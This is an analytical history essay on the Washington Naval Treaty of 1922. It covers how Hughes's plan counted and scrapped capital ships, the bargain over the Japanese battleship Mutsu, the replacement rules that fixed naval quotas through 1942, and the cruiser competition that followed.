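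Design mattered as much as age. Navies had changed their plans in light of the 1916 battle of Jutland between the British and German fleets, the largest battleship action of the war. When a member of Parliament asked in December 1922 how many capital ships embodied the lessons of Jutland, the answer in Hansard listed three completed ships for the United States, with two more building under the treaty, and two for Japan. Britain had the most tonnage, but its only ship on the list was the Hood, which embodied the lessons in part. Hughes had acknowledged such differences in December 1921, when he said of the exchange of ships over the Mutsu that the difference in tonnage was small but the difference in efficiency was considerable.

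The number of guns per ton could also vary widely. *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*, from the military website StrategyPage, compares the fleets of the early 1930s, after another treaty had removed several more ships. The United States then had as many capital ships as Britain and over 35 per cent more heavy guns, but it could fire only about 10 per cent more weight of shell, so the average British shell must have been over a fifth heavier. The United States had two thirds more ships than Japan, about 80 per cent more guns and 73 per cent more weight of fire. A 5:3 tonnage ratio is a lead of 67 per cent, so tonnage tracked firepower fairly well for these two navies.

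Tonnage was a poorer guide to speed. Japan and Britain each kept four battlecruisers, which were faster than battleships. The United States had none in service, and Hughes had offered to scrap all six that it was building, so every American capital ship on his list was a battleship. The navy later converted two of the six into aircraft carriers, which did not count as capital ships. A 27,000-ton ship counted the same whether it was fast or slow, but the faster fleet can usually choose whether to fight, which mattered a good deal to a navy that expected to be outnumbered.

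## Scrapping the ships under construction

Hughes counted unfinished ships as naval strength and then proposed to scrap them. His plan required the United States, Britain and Japan to give up thirty-four capital ships that they had planned or begun. About a third existed only as designs and orders, so cancelling them was easy. The rest were already on slipways or afloat, and the governments had to agree on what would make a half-built battleship useless.

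### What "stop now" required of each navy

The United States had fifteen ships to give up. Three were sister battleships of 32,600 tons, the Colorado, the Washington and the West Virginia, and the first two were already afloat. Six larger battleships of 43,200 tons and six battlecruisers of about 43,500 tons were still on the slipways. Hughes had said that some of the fifteen were 60 to over 80 per cent complete, which can only have been true of the three sisters. The South Dakota, the Indiana and the Montana, three of the six larger battleships, were 38.5, 34.7 and 27.6 per cent complete when the navy stopped work on them.

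Britain had only the four new Hoods to give up. The Admiralty had ordered them from private yards on 24 October 1921, nineteen days before Hughes spoke, and at least one builder was already preparing keel blocks and hull plates. The design had grown to 48,400 tons a ship, or about 194,000 tons in all, compared with the American estimate of 172,000. The Admiralty suspended the orders within days of the speech and cancelled them in February 1922.

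Japan's list was the most varied. Under the American proposal, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Japan would abandon eight ships it had not begun. Only two of these, the Kii and the Owari, had names; the others had numbers. Japan would also scrap the Mutsu and six less advanced ships.

Several of the ships escaped the plan in the end:

| Ships | Stage in November 1921 | What happened to them |
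|---|---|---|
| US battleships Colorado, Washington, West Virginia | Two afloat, one a week from launching | Two completed, Washington sunk |
| Six larger US battleships | On the slipway | All scrapped |
| Six US battlecruisers | On the slipway | Four scrapped, two converted to aircraft carriers |
| Four British new Hoods | Ordered | Cancelled |
| Japanese battleship Mutsu | Afloat | Kept |
| Japanese battleships Tosa, Kaga | On the slipway | Tosa destroyed, Kaga converted to a carrier |
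| Japanese battlecruisers Amagi, Akagi | On the slipway | Amagi scrapped, Akagi converted to a carrier |
| Japanese battlecruisers Atago, Takao | Material gathered | Abandoned |
| Eight other Japanese ships | Not begun | Abandoned |

A bargain in December 1921 saved the Mutsu, the Colorado and the West Virginia, and a separate clause in the treaty allowed the conversions.

### Comparing the sacrifices

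Hughes had promised that the sacrifices would be fair, but he did not say how to measure them. The Americans gave up far more than anyone else in money spent. Hughes put the figure for the fifteen American ships at over $330 million but gave none for the British and Japanese ships.

The Navy Department later published much lower figures. In November 1924 it reported on the eleven new ships it had scrapped, which were the fifteen minus the two completed battleships and the two battlecruisers that became carriers. According to *Ships Scrapped* (1924), a cable printed in the New Zealand newspaper Press, the government had spent $154 million on the eleven, and they would have cost $462 million to complete. By cost, they were about a third built, which agrees with the percentages for the South Dakota and its sisters.

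The two figures are hard to reconcile. If Hughes's figure was right, the other four ships had already cost some $176 million by November 1921, but at the Navy's average of about $990 a ton, all four would have cost only about $150 million when finished. Hughes may have included contracts not yet paid, or guns and armour that the government could use elsewhere. The army did take guns made for the cancelled battleships, and the navy used their boilers and armour to modernise older ships. The Americans probably lost well under $330 million, and the programme was less advanced than that figure implied.

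By tonnage, the three sacrifices look more even. If every unfinished ship on the November lists counts at its full planned size, the United States was to give up 845,740 tons, or 63 per cent of everything it had built or was building. Japan was to give up 448,928 tons, or 60 per cent, and Britain 583,375 tons, or 49 per cent. The Japanese total leaves out the eight ships not yet begun. If they were about the same size as the other seven new ships, Japan was giving up around 72 per cent of the fleet it had planned. A Japanese admiral could therefore claim that Japan was giving up the largest share if ships not yet begun were counted, while Hughes could claim the same for the United States if they were not.

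Britain's share consisted mostly of finished ships of little military value. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) reprints a naval critic's complaint that over half of the tonnage due for destruction was too old, slow or weakly armed for a modern battle fleet. He added that some American naval authorities had for years wanted to get rid of fifteen of the seventeen old battleships on the American list, because the navy would be more efficient without them. He thought the treaty left the fighting power of the fleets much as it was and prevented them from growing. If he was right, as he seems to have been, almost the whole sacrifice was in the new ships.

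### How to make a ship useless

The November proposal left the method of disposal for the powers to agree on later. Their rules appear in the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States, and they cover every capital ship that a power was not allowed to keep, whether finished or not. A navy had to put each one into a condition in which it could not be used in combat. It could do this in one of three ways:

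- sink the ship permanently;
- break it up, which meant destroying or removing all the machinery, boilers and armour and all the deck, side and bottom plating;
- convert it to a target for gunnery practice and nothing else. Each power could keep only one capital ship for this purpose at a time.

Breaking up a battleship takes a long time, so the treaty set two deadlines. Each navy had to make the ship incapable of further warlike service within six months of the treaty coming into force, and finally dispose of it within eighteen. The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, so these deadlines fell in February 1924 and February 1925. To meet the first, the navy had to remove or destroy the guns, ammunition, torpedoes, fire-control instruments, wireless sets and revolving parts of the turrets. It also had to take off the conning tower and all the side armour, or else all the main engines.

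The first deadline mattered most for security because a ship without its turrets and either its armour or its engines would need a major rebuild before it could fight again, and other navies would probably notice the work. The treaty also kept ships from returning to service in two other ways. It barred the powers from rebuilding a scrapped ship as another kind of warship, apart from the permitted carriers, and from giving or selling a warship to a foreign navy.

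A power could keep some old ships until their replacements were ready, and these followed a different scrapping timetable, which started when the new ships were completed. In 1924 an American campaigner complained that Britain still had four old battleships that it had promised to destroy. The Times's naval correspondent, in *Battleship Strength* (1924), answered that their successors, the Nelson and the Rodney, had not been launched. A boilermakers' dispute had delayed them, so Britain did not yet have to start scrapping the old ships.

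The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each navy reported its own progress, and the others relied on these reports and on their attachés. Compliance seems to have been good and sometimes early. *Turning Battleships Into Scrap-Heaps*, a newspaper summary from August 1923, reported that Britain had disabled eighteen of its twenty-four old ships and sold seventeen of them before the treaty came into force. Japan had disarmed nine of its ten old ships and suspended work on its new ones when it signed, but had not yet scrapped the new hulls. Waiting allowed Japan to resume work if another power refused to ratify.

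At the final deadline, the US Navy reported on twenty-four ships it had scrapped and sold, fourteen old battleships and ten unfinished hulls. Time's *18th Mensiversary* gave their cost as $197,418,620 and the proceeds as $2,257,474, or a little over one cent on the dollar. Scrapping a capital ship destroys almost all of its value, so a government cannot easily reverse the decision.

### Hulls that became aircraft carriers

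The treaty let each power convert two of the ships on its scrapping list into aircraft carriers, with economy as the stated reason. Carriers were normally limited to 27,000 tons, but each power could build up to two of as much as 33,000 tons, and these could include the converted ships. Each of these larger carriers could have no more than eight guns above 6 inches in caliber, and none above 8 inches, so that no power could keep a battlecruiser in service by adding a flight deck.

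The American navy chose to convert the battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga into aircraft carriers. They had been designed to displace about 43,500 tons, and the treaty limited converted carriers to 33,000, so the builders had to leave out more than 10,000 tons, chiefly the heavy guns, turrets and side armour that had made them capital ships. Japan planned to convert the battlecruisers Akagi and Amagi, but the earthquake of September 1923 wrecked the Amagi on its slipway, and the navy converted the battleship Kaga instead.

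A power's large carriers counted toward its total carrier tonnage. Hughes had proposed limits of 80,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 48,000 for Japan. Two converted hulls at the maximum size come to 66,000 tons, so Japan could not have converted both under his proposal. The treaty kept the 5:3 ratio but raised the limits to 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan, which gave Japan room for both conversions and another 15,000 tons of carriers.

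The conversions reduced the American and Japanese sacrifices but not Britain's, since Britain had not laid down any of the new Hoods. They also shifted some of the competition to aircraft carriers, which navies still regarded as experimental. The Akagi and the Kaga sailed with the Japanese force that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

### The end of the Washington

The Washington went through almost every stage of this process. The New York Shipbuilding Corporation laid down the ship at Camden, New Jersey, on 30 June 1919 and launched it on 1 September 1921 (Cressman 2016, *Washington (BB-47)*). Ten weeks later Hughes put it on the list for destruction.

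The yard kept building until 8 February 1922, two days after the five powers signed the treaty and almost three months after Hughes had called for an immediate halt. The hull was then 75.9 per cent complete. Continuing was a sensible precaution, because the United States would have had a battleship within months if the talks had failed. The continued work also shows that the Americans did not treat their own proposal as binding until the others had signed.

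Counted in proportion to its completion, the unfinished Washington added about 24,700 tons to existing American strength. The Arkansas, a completed battleship that the navy kept, added 26,000. The Washington therefore supported the American claim to parity with Britain nearly as much as the Arkansas did, although it never joined the fleet and was destroyed under the resulting agreement.

At the official December 1921 estimate of 90 per cent complete, the ship would have counted as some 29,300 tons. The difference of 4,600 tons on a single ship shows how widely estimates could vary, even for a hull visible from the Delaware River.

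The navy could complete two of the three sister ships, and it chose the Colorado and the West Virginia. It scrapped the Washington, which may have been closer to completion than the West Virginia. The Washington had been launched eleven weeks earlier, and the West Virginia was only about 60 per cent complete by cost at the time of the choice. The treaty did not require a power to keep the ships closest to completion.

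In November 1924, three months before the final deadline, William Shearer went to court to save the Washington. He was a former Navy Department expert and the campaigner who complained about Britain's old battleships. *Naval Strength*, a press cable of 10 November, reported that he had obtained a temporary injunction against the navy secretary, Curtis Wilbur, on the ground that sinking the ship would cost taxpayers $30 million. That is roughly the price of the finished ship at the Navy's average cost per ton, and the government had yet to spend about a quarter of it. Shearer also alleged that only the United States was carrying out the treaty's scrapping rules. The Times's correspondent replied that France and Italy had no ships due for scrapping until 1930 and 1931, that Japan was reporting its progress, and that Britain had one ship left to destroy.

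Wilbur filed his answer on 14 November. According to the cable *Battleship to Be Sunk*, he acknowledged that the treaty allowed Britain more capital-ship tonnage than the United States. The injunction did not last long, and the navy sank the ship on 25 November.

Before sinking the Washington, the navy used its hull to test weapons. Crews hit it with two torpedoes, each carrying 400 pounds of explosive, and set off three one-ton bombs close alongside, which left it leaning three degrees. They exploded another 400 pounds of TNT on board, and it stayed afloat. Two days later they dropped fourteen 14-inch shells on it from 4,000 feet, and only one got through the deck. The battleships Texas and New York then sank it with fourteen more shells of the same size. The navy concluded from these tests that its battleships needed thicker deck armour and a triple bottom.

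### Would the ships have been built anyway?

Critics have long argued that the United States gave up ships it was never going to finish. Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* (1966), judges that Congress, the public and most of the presidents of the period made it unlikely that the navy would ever have completed the 1916 programme. His evidence is that in the years after the treaty Congress refused to build the fleet up even to the strength the treaties allowed.

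The cost figures give the argument some force. Finishing the eleven scrapped ships would have cost another $308 million, while officials expected destroying American capital ships to cost about $25 million in total, including payments to cancel contracts. Scrapping was the obvious choice for a Congress that wanted to save money. Congress's later refusals are weaker evidence because the treaty had already ended the race in capital ships. In 1928, Congress could leave the navy below its limit without any risk that Japan would launch eight new battleships. It would have faced a harder decision in 1922 if the conference had collapsed.

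Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, extends the argument to all three powers, holding that arms control usually confirms decisions that governments have already made at home. From 1919 the British government told its forces to budget on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for ten years, and Parliament cut the navy heavily. Congress was trying to balance its budget. After hearing of the American invitation, Katō Tomosaburō, who had designed Japan's sixteen-ship programme, said that there was "no chance" of building it and that he wanted to scrap it when he could.

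Katō's remark is the best evidence that these governments had already decided to stop building, since he was the minister in charge of the programme. The British case is less convincing. Two years after adopting the ten-year assumption, and less than three weeks before the conference, the same government ordered four of the largest warships in the world. The order may have been partly a bargaining counter, but the contracts were real. Japan also kept building until it signed.

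Costlow's own evidence also suggests that the race could have restarted. During the conference, senior officers in Tokyo told Katō that if the talks broke down over Japan's demand for 70 per cent, a much keener building competition would inevitably follow, and that Japan could not match American numbers. They evidently believed that the Americans would build without a treaty. They may have overestimated Congress's willingness to fund the ships, but the threat of American building worked because they believed it.

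The American loss from scrapping is easier to judge ship by ship than for the programme as a whole. The United States finished the Colorado and the West Virginia under the treaty, so Congress would almost certainly have finished the Washington too, and scrapping it was a real loss. The other twelve ships were on average less than a third built, and their fate depended on a Congress that had just asked for a conference to reduce naval building. They had some value as a threat, but nobody could have been sure they would be finished.

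Andrade adds that, even if the United States had completed its whole 1916 programme, Japanese building would probably have taken Japan well past three fifths of American battleship strength. This assumes that Japan would have finished a programme that Katō had already given up on, but Japan would also have passed three fifths in a more modest case. If Congress had paid only for the three sisters, Japan had finished only the five ships it had already laid down, and both sides had retired their older ships, Japan would have had about 506,000 tons against 598,000 for the United States, or 85 per cent.

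## The battleship Mutsu and the dispute over the base date

When the Americans calculated each navy's share under Hughes's plan, a ship 97 per cent complete counted for almost as much as a finished one. But under the plan's scrapping rules, a state could keep a modern ship it had finished by 12 November 1921 and had to destroy one it had not, however little work remained. The Japanese battleship Mutsu was the only ship so close to completion that the governments disagreed about whether it was finished. The exception they made for it changed the fleets and quotas of all three navies.

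### Was the ship complete?

The American proposal, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, lists the Mutsu among the battleships Japan should scrap and gives its stage as "launched". The naval arsenal at Yokosuka had laid the ship down on 1 June 1918 and launched it on 31 May 1920. The label was accurate but not very informative, because the Mutsu had been afloat for more than seventeen months when Hughes presented the proposal, while the Washington, which the proposal put at the same stage, had been afloat for ten weeks.

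In a written answer of 28 February 1921, the British government gave the middle of that year as the Mutsu's probable completion date, and dates in 1923 for the next four Japanese ships (Hansard, 1921). The Japanese navy commissioned the Mutsu on 24 October 1921, nineteen days before the speech. This was months later than the British had forecast, which makes it unlikely that Tokyo rushed the ship into service so that it would be counted.

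Some evidence supports the American view that the Mutsu was unfinished. It did not join a battleship division until 1 December, and Papers Past's *British Naval Activity*, a 1923 account, describes it as "just completing for sea" in the dockyard. A navy can commission a ship while workmen are still aboard. But the Mutsu already had a captain and was at most a few weeks from joining the fleet, so Japan had the better case. The American proposal did not define "complete", so the delegates had no rule for settling the point.

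The Japanese also pointed out that the public, including schoolchildren, had helped pay for the ship. The donations made the Mutsu much harder for Katō to give up, though they had no bearing on whether it was finished. He would have had to explain to the donors why Japan was destroying its newest battleship, weeks after commissioning it, because the Americans had listed it as unfinished.

### The bargaining of December 1921

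By 19 November, the Australian Press Association was reporting from Washington that the controversy over Japan's strength centred more and more on the Mutsu. The talks reached a deadlock on 30 November. Tokyo was still unwilling to give up the ship, though it was by then ready to drop its demand for 70 per cent, as the American ambassador reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* after a meeting of Japan's Privy Council.

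Hughes, Balfour and Katō then met privately, with the British official Maurice Hankey taking notes. Navy General Board, a naval history website that shares its name with the American admirals' board, reconstructs the talks from Hankey's memoranda. On 12 December Hughes told the others that if Japan kept the Mutsu, the United States and Britain would "have to build". They began to compare ships by whether their designs drew on the lessons of Jutland. Hughes's original plan had left each navy with one recent ship (the Maryland for the United States, the Nagato for Japan and the Hood for Britain), so keeping the Mutsu would give Japan two.

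On 13 December Hughes proposed that the United States finish the Colorado and the Washington. Balfour objected that this left Britain with nothing comparable. He said that the Hood had been designed before Jutland, and that although the navy had altered the ship as far as it could, it would have built something quite different after the battle. He asked to build two of the new Hoods, which at 48,400 tons each were far above the 35,000-ton limit that Hughes had proposed for future capital ships. In return he offered to scrap more of the older British ships.

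Katō had no instructions from Tokyo but said he would personally take the risk of agreeing. Navy General Board infers that Japan wanted the Mutsu as a counterweight to the United States, not Britain. That is plausible, though Katō may simply have wanted to keep his ship and get a treaty. Hughes refused because he thought ships of that size and quality would upset the balance between the British and American fleets, and he held out for 35,000 tons. Balfour answered that Britain needed the extra tonnage to make up for its inferior older ships.

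The next day Balfour offered to scrap four ships of the King George V type in exchange for the two large ones. Hughes wanted the battlecruiser Tiger as well. The tonnages in the treaty show what he was after:

- Balfour's offer would have added 96,800 tons and removed about 91,500, so the British fleet would have grown by some 5,300 tons.
- With the Tiger's 28,500 tons also gone, it would have shrunk by about 23,200.
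- Under the final settlement, two ships of 35,000 tons for the same four old ones, it shrank by 21,500.

Hughes's two versions left Britain with nearly the same total tonnage. Balfour kept the Tiger and accepted smaller new ships.

The three men agreed that evening, and Hughes announced the terms on 15 December. The treaty differs from those terms in a few details. The official statement, printed in Papers Past, gave the size of the new British ships as 35,000 "legend" tons by the British method, or 37,000 by the American one, while the treaty limits them to 35,000 tons of standard displacement. Navy General Board names the fourth British ship in the agreement as the Erin, but the treaty names the Thunderer.

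The Americans also replaced one of their two ships, the Washington, with the West Virginia. According to the website, Hughes suggested finishing the ships on which the navy had spent the most. According to a cable of 16 December, the West Virginia was also cheaper to keep. Both claims are doubtful, since the Washington may have been further along in construction. The treaty leaves the question open by allowing two ships of the West Virginia class without naming them.

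### Five new battleships for seven old ones

Article II of the treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, allowed the American and British exchanges. The Mutsu simply replaced the Settsu on Japan's list. The tonnages below come from the treaty, except for that of the Settsu, a ship the treaty does not list, which displaced about 21,400 tons.

| | New ships kept or built | Older ships given up | Change in tons | Fleet afterwards |
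|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Mutsu (33,800) | Settsu | +12,400 | 10 ships, 301,320 tons |
| United States | Colorado, West Virginia (32,600 each) | North Dakota, Delaware | +25,200 | 18 ships, 525,850 tons |
| Britain | Nelson, Rodney (35,000 each) | Thunderer, King George V, Ajax, Centurion | −21,500 | 20 ships, 558,950 tons |

Hughes had little reason to ask for compensation on tonnage alone. On the November figures, keeping the Mutsu and scrapping the Settsu instead would have raised Japan from 60 to about 62 per cent of the American fleet, and the American exchange brought it down to 59. The treaty gives lower tonnages for the other Japanese ships than the November figures do, and on the treaty's figures Japan would have had 60.2 per cent with the Mutsu and no American compensation.

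Hughes based his argument on quality instead, because Japan would have two ships of the latest design. At 5:3, one extra Japanese ship corresponds to one and two-thirds American ships, which the Americans rounded up to two. Britain also got two because it was entitled to parity with the United States. The United States ended up with three ships of the latest design to Japan's two, so Japan had 67 per cent of the American number. A fourth American ship would have reduced that to 50 per cent.

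This argument depended on which ships counted as modern. In December 1922 the British government counted three completed post-Jutland ships for the United States, even without the Colorado and the West Virginia. These were the Maryland and, presumably, the Tennessee and the California, which carried 14-inch guns, while the Maryland, the Nagato and the Mutsu had 16-inch ones. On that count the United States would have led Japan by three to two without building any more ships. Hughes had proposed in November 1921 that tonnage should measure naval strength. In December he used gun size and design date instead, which favoured the United States.

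The compensation was much cheaper for the United States than for Britain. The Americans already had two hulls well under construction, while Britain had to build two battleships from the keel up during a naval holiday. In May 1922 Commander Bellairs, a member of Parliament, asked whether the government could postpone the decision for a year, since it planned to spend only £127,040 on each ship in the current year. Austen Chamberlain, who led the House of Commons, replied that Britain had been ready to accept the original American plan if the other powers accepted it without qualification. Once Japan insisted on the Mutsu and the Americans on their two ships, he said, Britain had "no alternative" but to build if it was to maintain the ratios (Hansard, 1922).

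Chamberlain overstated the point. The treaty did not require Britain to build the Nelson and the Rodney. If it had built nothing, it would still have had the largest of the three fleets by tonnage, but no ship designed after Jutland. According to Papers Past, Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, was highly pleased that Britain could build two modern ships to which it would otherwise have had no right. He added that the work would reduce unemployment and keep the shipbuilding industry together, and he thought Japan had been justified in refusing to destroy its newest and greatest ship.

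In return, Britain gave up much of its lead in size. By the treaty's figures, its fleet was 79,800 tons larger than the American one before the exchange and would be 33,100 tons larger once the new ships were complete.

### How the totals rose

The December agreement raised all three of the November plan's caps on replacement tonnage by 5 per cent:

| | November plan (tons) | Treaty (tons) | Increase (tons) | Ships of 35,000 tons allowed |
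|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 525,000 | 25,000 | 14.3, then 15 |
| Britain | 500,000 | 525,000 | 25,000 | 14.3, then 15 |
| Japan | 300,000 | 315,000 | 15,000 | 8.6, then 9 |

The delegates did not publish a calculation for the new American cap, but it is close to the American fleet's 525,850 tons after the exchange. Unlike the old cap, it also divides evenly into ships of the largest permitted size. Britain's cap had to equal the American one, and Japan's had to be three fifths of it. By keeping one ship, Japan therefore raised every country's quota, including its own, without changing the ratio.

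With fixed shares, an increase for one state spreads in a predictable way. If a state whose share of the combined quota is *s* gets *x* more tons, the combined quota rises by *x* ÷ *s*. Japan's share of the three-power total was 3/13, so its extra 15,000 tons came with a rise of 65,000 tons overall:

15,000 ÷ (3/13) = 65,000

If the United States, with its 5/13 share, had received the same 15,000 tons, the total would have risen by only 39,000 tons. An exception of a given size therefore raises the total most when it goes to a smaller member, because each larger member must then receive more than the exception to preserve the ratio.

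The change may also have raised the limits for France and Italy. The treaty gave each of them 175,000 tons, a third of the new American total. A third of the old total would have been about 167,000 tons, assuming the delegates had settled on the same ratio. The agreement of 15 December still depended on France and Italy accepting terms for their own capital ships.

This replacement tonnage was for the future. In the fleets, the three navies kept two fewer capital ships than under the original lists, because Britain gave up four old ones for two new ones. Their combined tonnage rose by about 16,000, but the more important change was that five new battleships, totaling about 169,000 tons, would replace seven old ones totaling about 153,000.

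### Ships close to the line

Hughes could not have avoided the problem by choosing a different date. If yards had completed the twenty unfinished American and Japanese ships at even intervals over three years, they would have finished one about every eight weeks, so any base date would have fallen within a month of a ship's completion. The actual completions were less evenly spaced, but a date in the spring of 1922 would have settled the Mutsu's status only to put the nearly finished Colorado's in doubt.

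A clear definition would have helped more. Hughes's cut-off for smaller warships depended on the date the keel was laid, and commissioning also has a date. If the proposal had counted a capital ship as complete on the day its navy commissioned it, the Mutsu would have been on Japan's list from the start, probably in place of the Settsu. The Americans might still have asked for two more ships, but they would have had to present them as an improvement to their own plan instead of as compensation for a Japanese exception. However, a government that knows such a rule in advance can commission a ship early.

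The plan could also have set tonnage limits and let each navy choose its ships. Japan would then have kept the Mutsu and scrapped an older ship without asking permission. But the United States would have had the same freedom and good reason to finish its best hulls, up to its own limit, and Britain would have had good reason to lay down new ones. Hughes listed specific ships because he wanted all building to stop. Any dispute about one ship therefore became a dispute about the list, and once he had changed it for Japan, he could hardly refuse to change it for Britain or his own navy.

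## How replacement rules turned the count into lasting quotas

The lists that Hughes, Balfour and Katō settled in December 1921 named individual ships, and the negotiators expected a capital ship to serve for about twenty years. If the treaty had only listed ships, each navy would have shrunk as its ships wore out, or the powers would have argued over every successor. The delegates therefore agreed on when a navy could start a new ship, how large it could be, and which old ship the navy had to give up in exchange. Under these rules, a count made on one day in 1921 set the size of fleets as far ahead as 1942.

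### The conditions for a new ship

His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) prints the rules in full. A navy could build a capital ship only on these conditions:

- The new ship had to replace one completed at least 20 years earlier, and the yard could not lay its keel until the old ship was 17.
- The yard could not lay the keel before 12 November 1931. The exceptions were Britain's Nelson and Rodney and a few French and Italian ships.
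- The ship could not displace more than 35,000 tons or carry a gun wider than 16 inches.
- The navy had to stay within its total replacement tonnage.

The age limits came from Hughes's plan. On the opening day, the Associated Press (1921) reported that the powers could replace ships at 20 years, and the American text already allowed them to start building a replacement when a ship was 17. The three-year gap was about the time a yard needed to build a battleship. Hughes had wanted the building holiday to last ten years from the signing, but the delegates changed this in the treaty to ten years from the day of his speech, so the holiday ended twelve weeks earlier.

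The limit on the size of each ship stopped the race from continuing within the quotas. Without it, the United States could have used its 525,000 tons to build ten ships of 52,500 tons, and Britain and Japan would have had to design ships to match. The Spectator pointed out in November 1921 that the limit was lower than the displacement of the Hood. With both total tonnage and ship size capped, a navy could build more and smaller ships than its rivals but not fewer and larger ones.

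The treaty also restricted work on the ships the navies kept. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons a ship of protection against aircraft and submarines, such as thicker decks or bulges along the hull. With a few exceptions, mostly for France and Italy, they could not change the side armour or the size or number of the main guns. Finished ships kept their existing tonnage ratings, so the sixteen finished American ships could gain 48,000 tons in total without using any quota.

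Hughes's proposal, as printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, also barred yards from making hull sections, engines or guns for a new capital ship before the government had authorised the ship. This would have prevented a navy from stockpiling parts during the holiday and then building very quickly. The treaty's replacement rules omit the ban and only require each power to tell the others which ships it meant to replace, when it authorised and laid down the new ones, and how large they were.

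### The timetable to 1942

The treaty added a table for each navy. For every year from 1922 to 1942, the American, British and Japanese tables list the ships to be scrapped, with their ages, and show when new ones would join the fleet. The new ships had no names yet, so the tables identify them by letters.

These tables addressed the British experts' warning that Britain's older ships would need replacing before the others. They gave the American and British navies the same timetable, with each laying down two ships in 1931, two in 1932, one in 1933, and so on up to fifteen. To follow it, both navies had to keep some ships well past 20 years. The American Florida and Utah would have served for 23 years and the British Renown for 24, while Britain's newest ships, the Nelson and the Rodney, would have been retired after 17.

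The next table shows the fleets that would have resulted, with the number of new 35,000-ton replacement ships in brackets. Each tonnage is the sum of the treaty's figures for the ships remaining that year.

| End of year | US ships | British ships | Japanese ships | US tons | British tons | Japanese tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 18 (0) | 20 (0) | 10 (0) | 525,850 | 558,950 | 301,320 |
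| 1934 | 17 (2) | 18 (2) | 10 (1) | 526,200 | 528,950 | 308,820 |
| 1936 | 15 (5) | 15 (5) | 9 (3) | 496,200 | 469,700 | 296,320 |
| 1939 | 15 (10) | 15 (10) | 9 (6) | 512,400 | 513,450 | 308,860 |
| 1942 | 15 (15) | 15 (15) | 9 (9) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |

Under the replacement schedule, the American, British and Japanese fleets would reach 15, 15 and 9 ships in 1936 and stay there. The new ships would also arrive in the agreed ratio, totalling 5, 5 and 3 by 1936 and 10, 10 and 6 by 1939. Britain would lose a quarter of its ships but only 6 per cent of its tonnage, because the new ships would be larger than the old ones. Japan would lose one ship and gain almost 14,000 tons.

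Although the treaty gave Britain and the United States equal total tonnage, the British fleet would go from 6 per cent heavier than the American one in 1925 to 5 per cent lighter in 1936, and would draw level again only in 1939. Britain would fall behind because the drafters had matched the number of ships, and the old ships it would still have in 1936 were smaller than the American ones.

### Shares that outlived the ships

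By the end of 1942 every ship that Hughes had counted would be gone. The Maryland, the Hood and the Nagato were due for scrapping in 1941 and the Mutsu a year later. The shares would remain, because the treaty set them as tonnages that did not depend on any particular ship. A navy that lost a battleship by accident could replace it at once and keep its share. It could not enlarge its share by buying a ship abroad, because the treaty barred the powers from acquiring capital ships except as replacements.

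Hughes had justified using existing strength by pointing to what each power would sacrifice if it stopped building in 1921. That is a good enough reason for the fleets of 1922 but a weaker one for those of 1942. By then the money spent on the unfinished American hulls would have been twenty years in the past, and Japan might have had a larger economy and a better claim to more ships. The argument for a permanent ratio is that reopening it with every replacement would have revived the dispute over each power's needs, which Hughes thought the powers could never settle. I think this justifies keeping the shares for some years, but not indefinitely.

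Any power could ask for a conference to revise the treaty if it thought a change of circumstances had affected its security, and the United States had to call one after eight years to consider new technology. But changes required mutual agreement, so the powers with larger shares could refuse. In peacetime, a state that wanted a larger share and could not persuade the others could only give notice and end the treaty for everyone.

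### Building below the line

Since the yards could not build battleships, the navies competed in cruisers, the next size down. The treaty barred warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers from displacing more than 10,000 tons or carrying guns larger than 8 inches, but it did not limit their number. A cruiser just inside both limits was therefore the most powerful gun-armed warship that a navy could build in any quantity.

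Hughes had tried to extend the capital-ship ratio to smaller ships. He proposed combined cruiser and destroyer limits of 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan. A cable of 20 December 1921 on Papers Past reported that France had accepted 175,000 tons of capital ships but refused the same proportion for cruisers, torpedo craft and submarines, which it regarded as defensive. When France ratified the treaty in 1923, it added a declaration that the ratios did not express the importance of each power's maritime interests and could not apply to other kinds of ship.

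France's refusal to limit submarines made it hard for Britain to accept a limit on its own smaller ships. German submarines had brought the Allies close to defeat in the First World War, and Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, writes that only destroyers and escorts in massive numbers had stopped them.

Over the next five years Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined, according to a history of the treaties published by the U.S. Naval Institute. That figure somewhat overstates the shift to smaller ships because it includes the battleships Nelson and Rodney. American admirals wanted to follow. In 1925 the chief of naval operations, Edward Eberle, recommended 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, partly to make up for the western Pacific bases that the treaty barred the United States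 from fortifying. Congress authorised eight but paid for only two at first. Its reluctance to spend, which might also have kept the United States from finishing its battleships, made the country slow to join the competition in cruisers.

The treaty's 10,000-ton upper limit for cruisers soon became their normal size. By 1930 the United States was planning fifteen heavy cruisers totaling 150,000 tons, or exactly 10,000 each. Without a treaty, navies would probably still have built many cruisers, since Britain had long trade routes to protect, but they would have been less likely to all settle on ships of nearly the same size.

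Hall concludes that the treaties failed to stop naval rivalry, and that their collapse showed the weakness of a system that left out some states and some types of weapon. The first conclusion seems too harsh for the 1920s. A heavy cruiser displaced less than a third as much as a new battleship, so the rivalry continued at a much lower cost.

### The London treaty of 1930

By the late 1920s the building holiday was nearing its end, and the replacement tables would soon allow the navies to start spending heavily again. Britain wanted to delay this. A British statement in the U.S. State Department's diplomatic papers for 1928 proposed extending the life of capital ships from 20 to 26 years and limiting new ones to under 30,000 tons. A navy with fifteen capital ships would then need about seven new ones every twelve years instead of nine.

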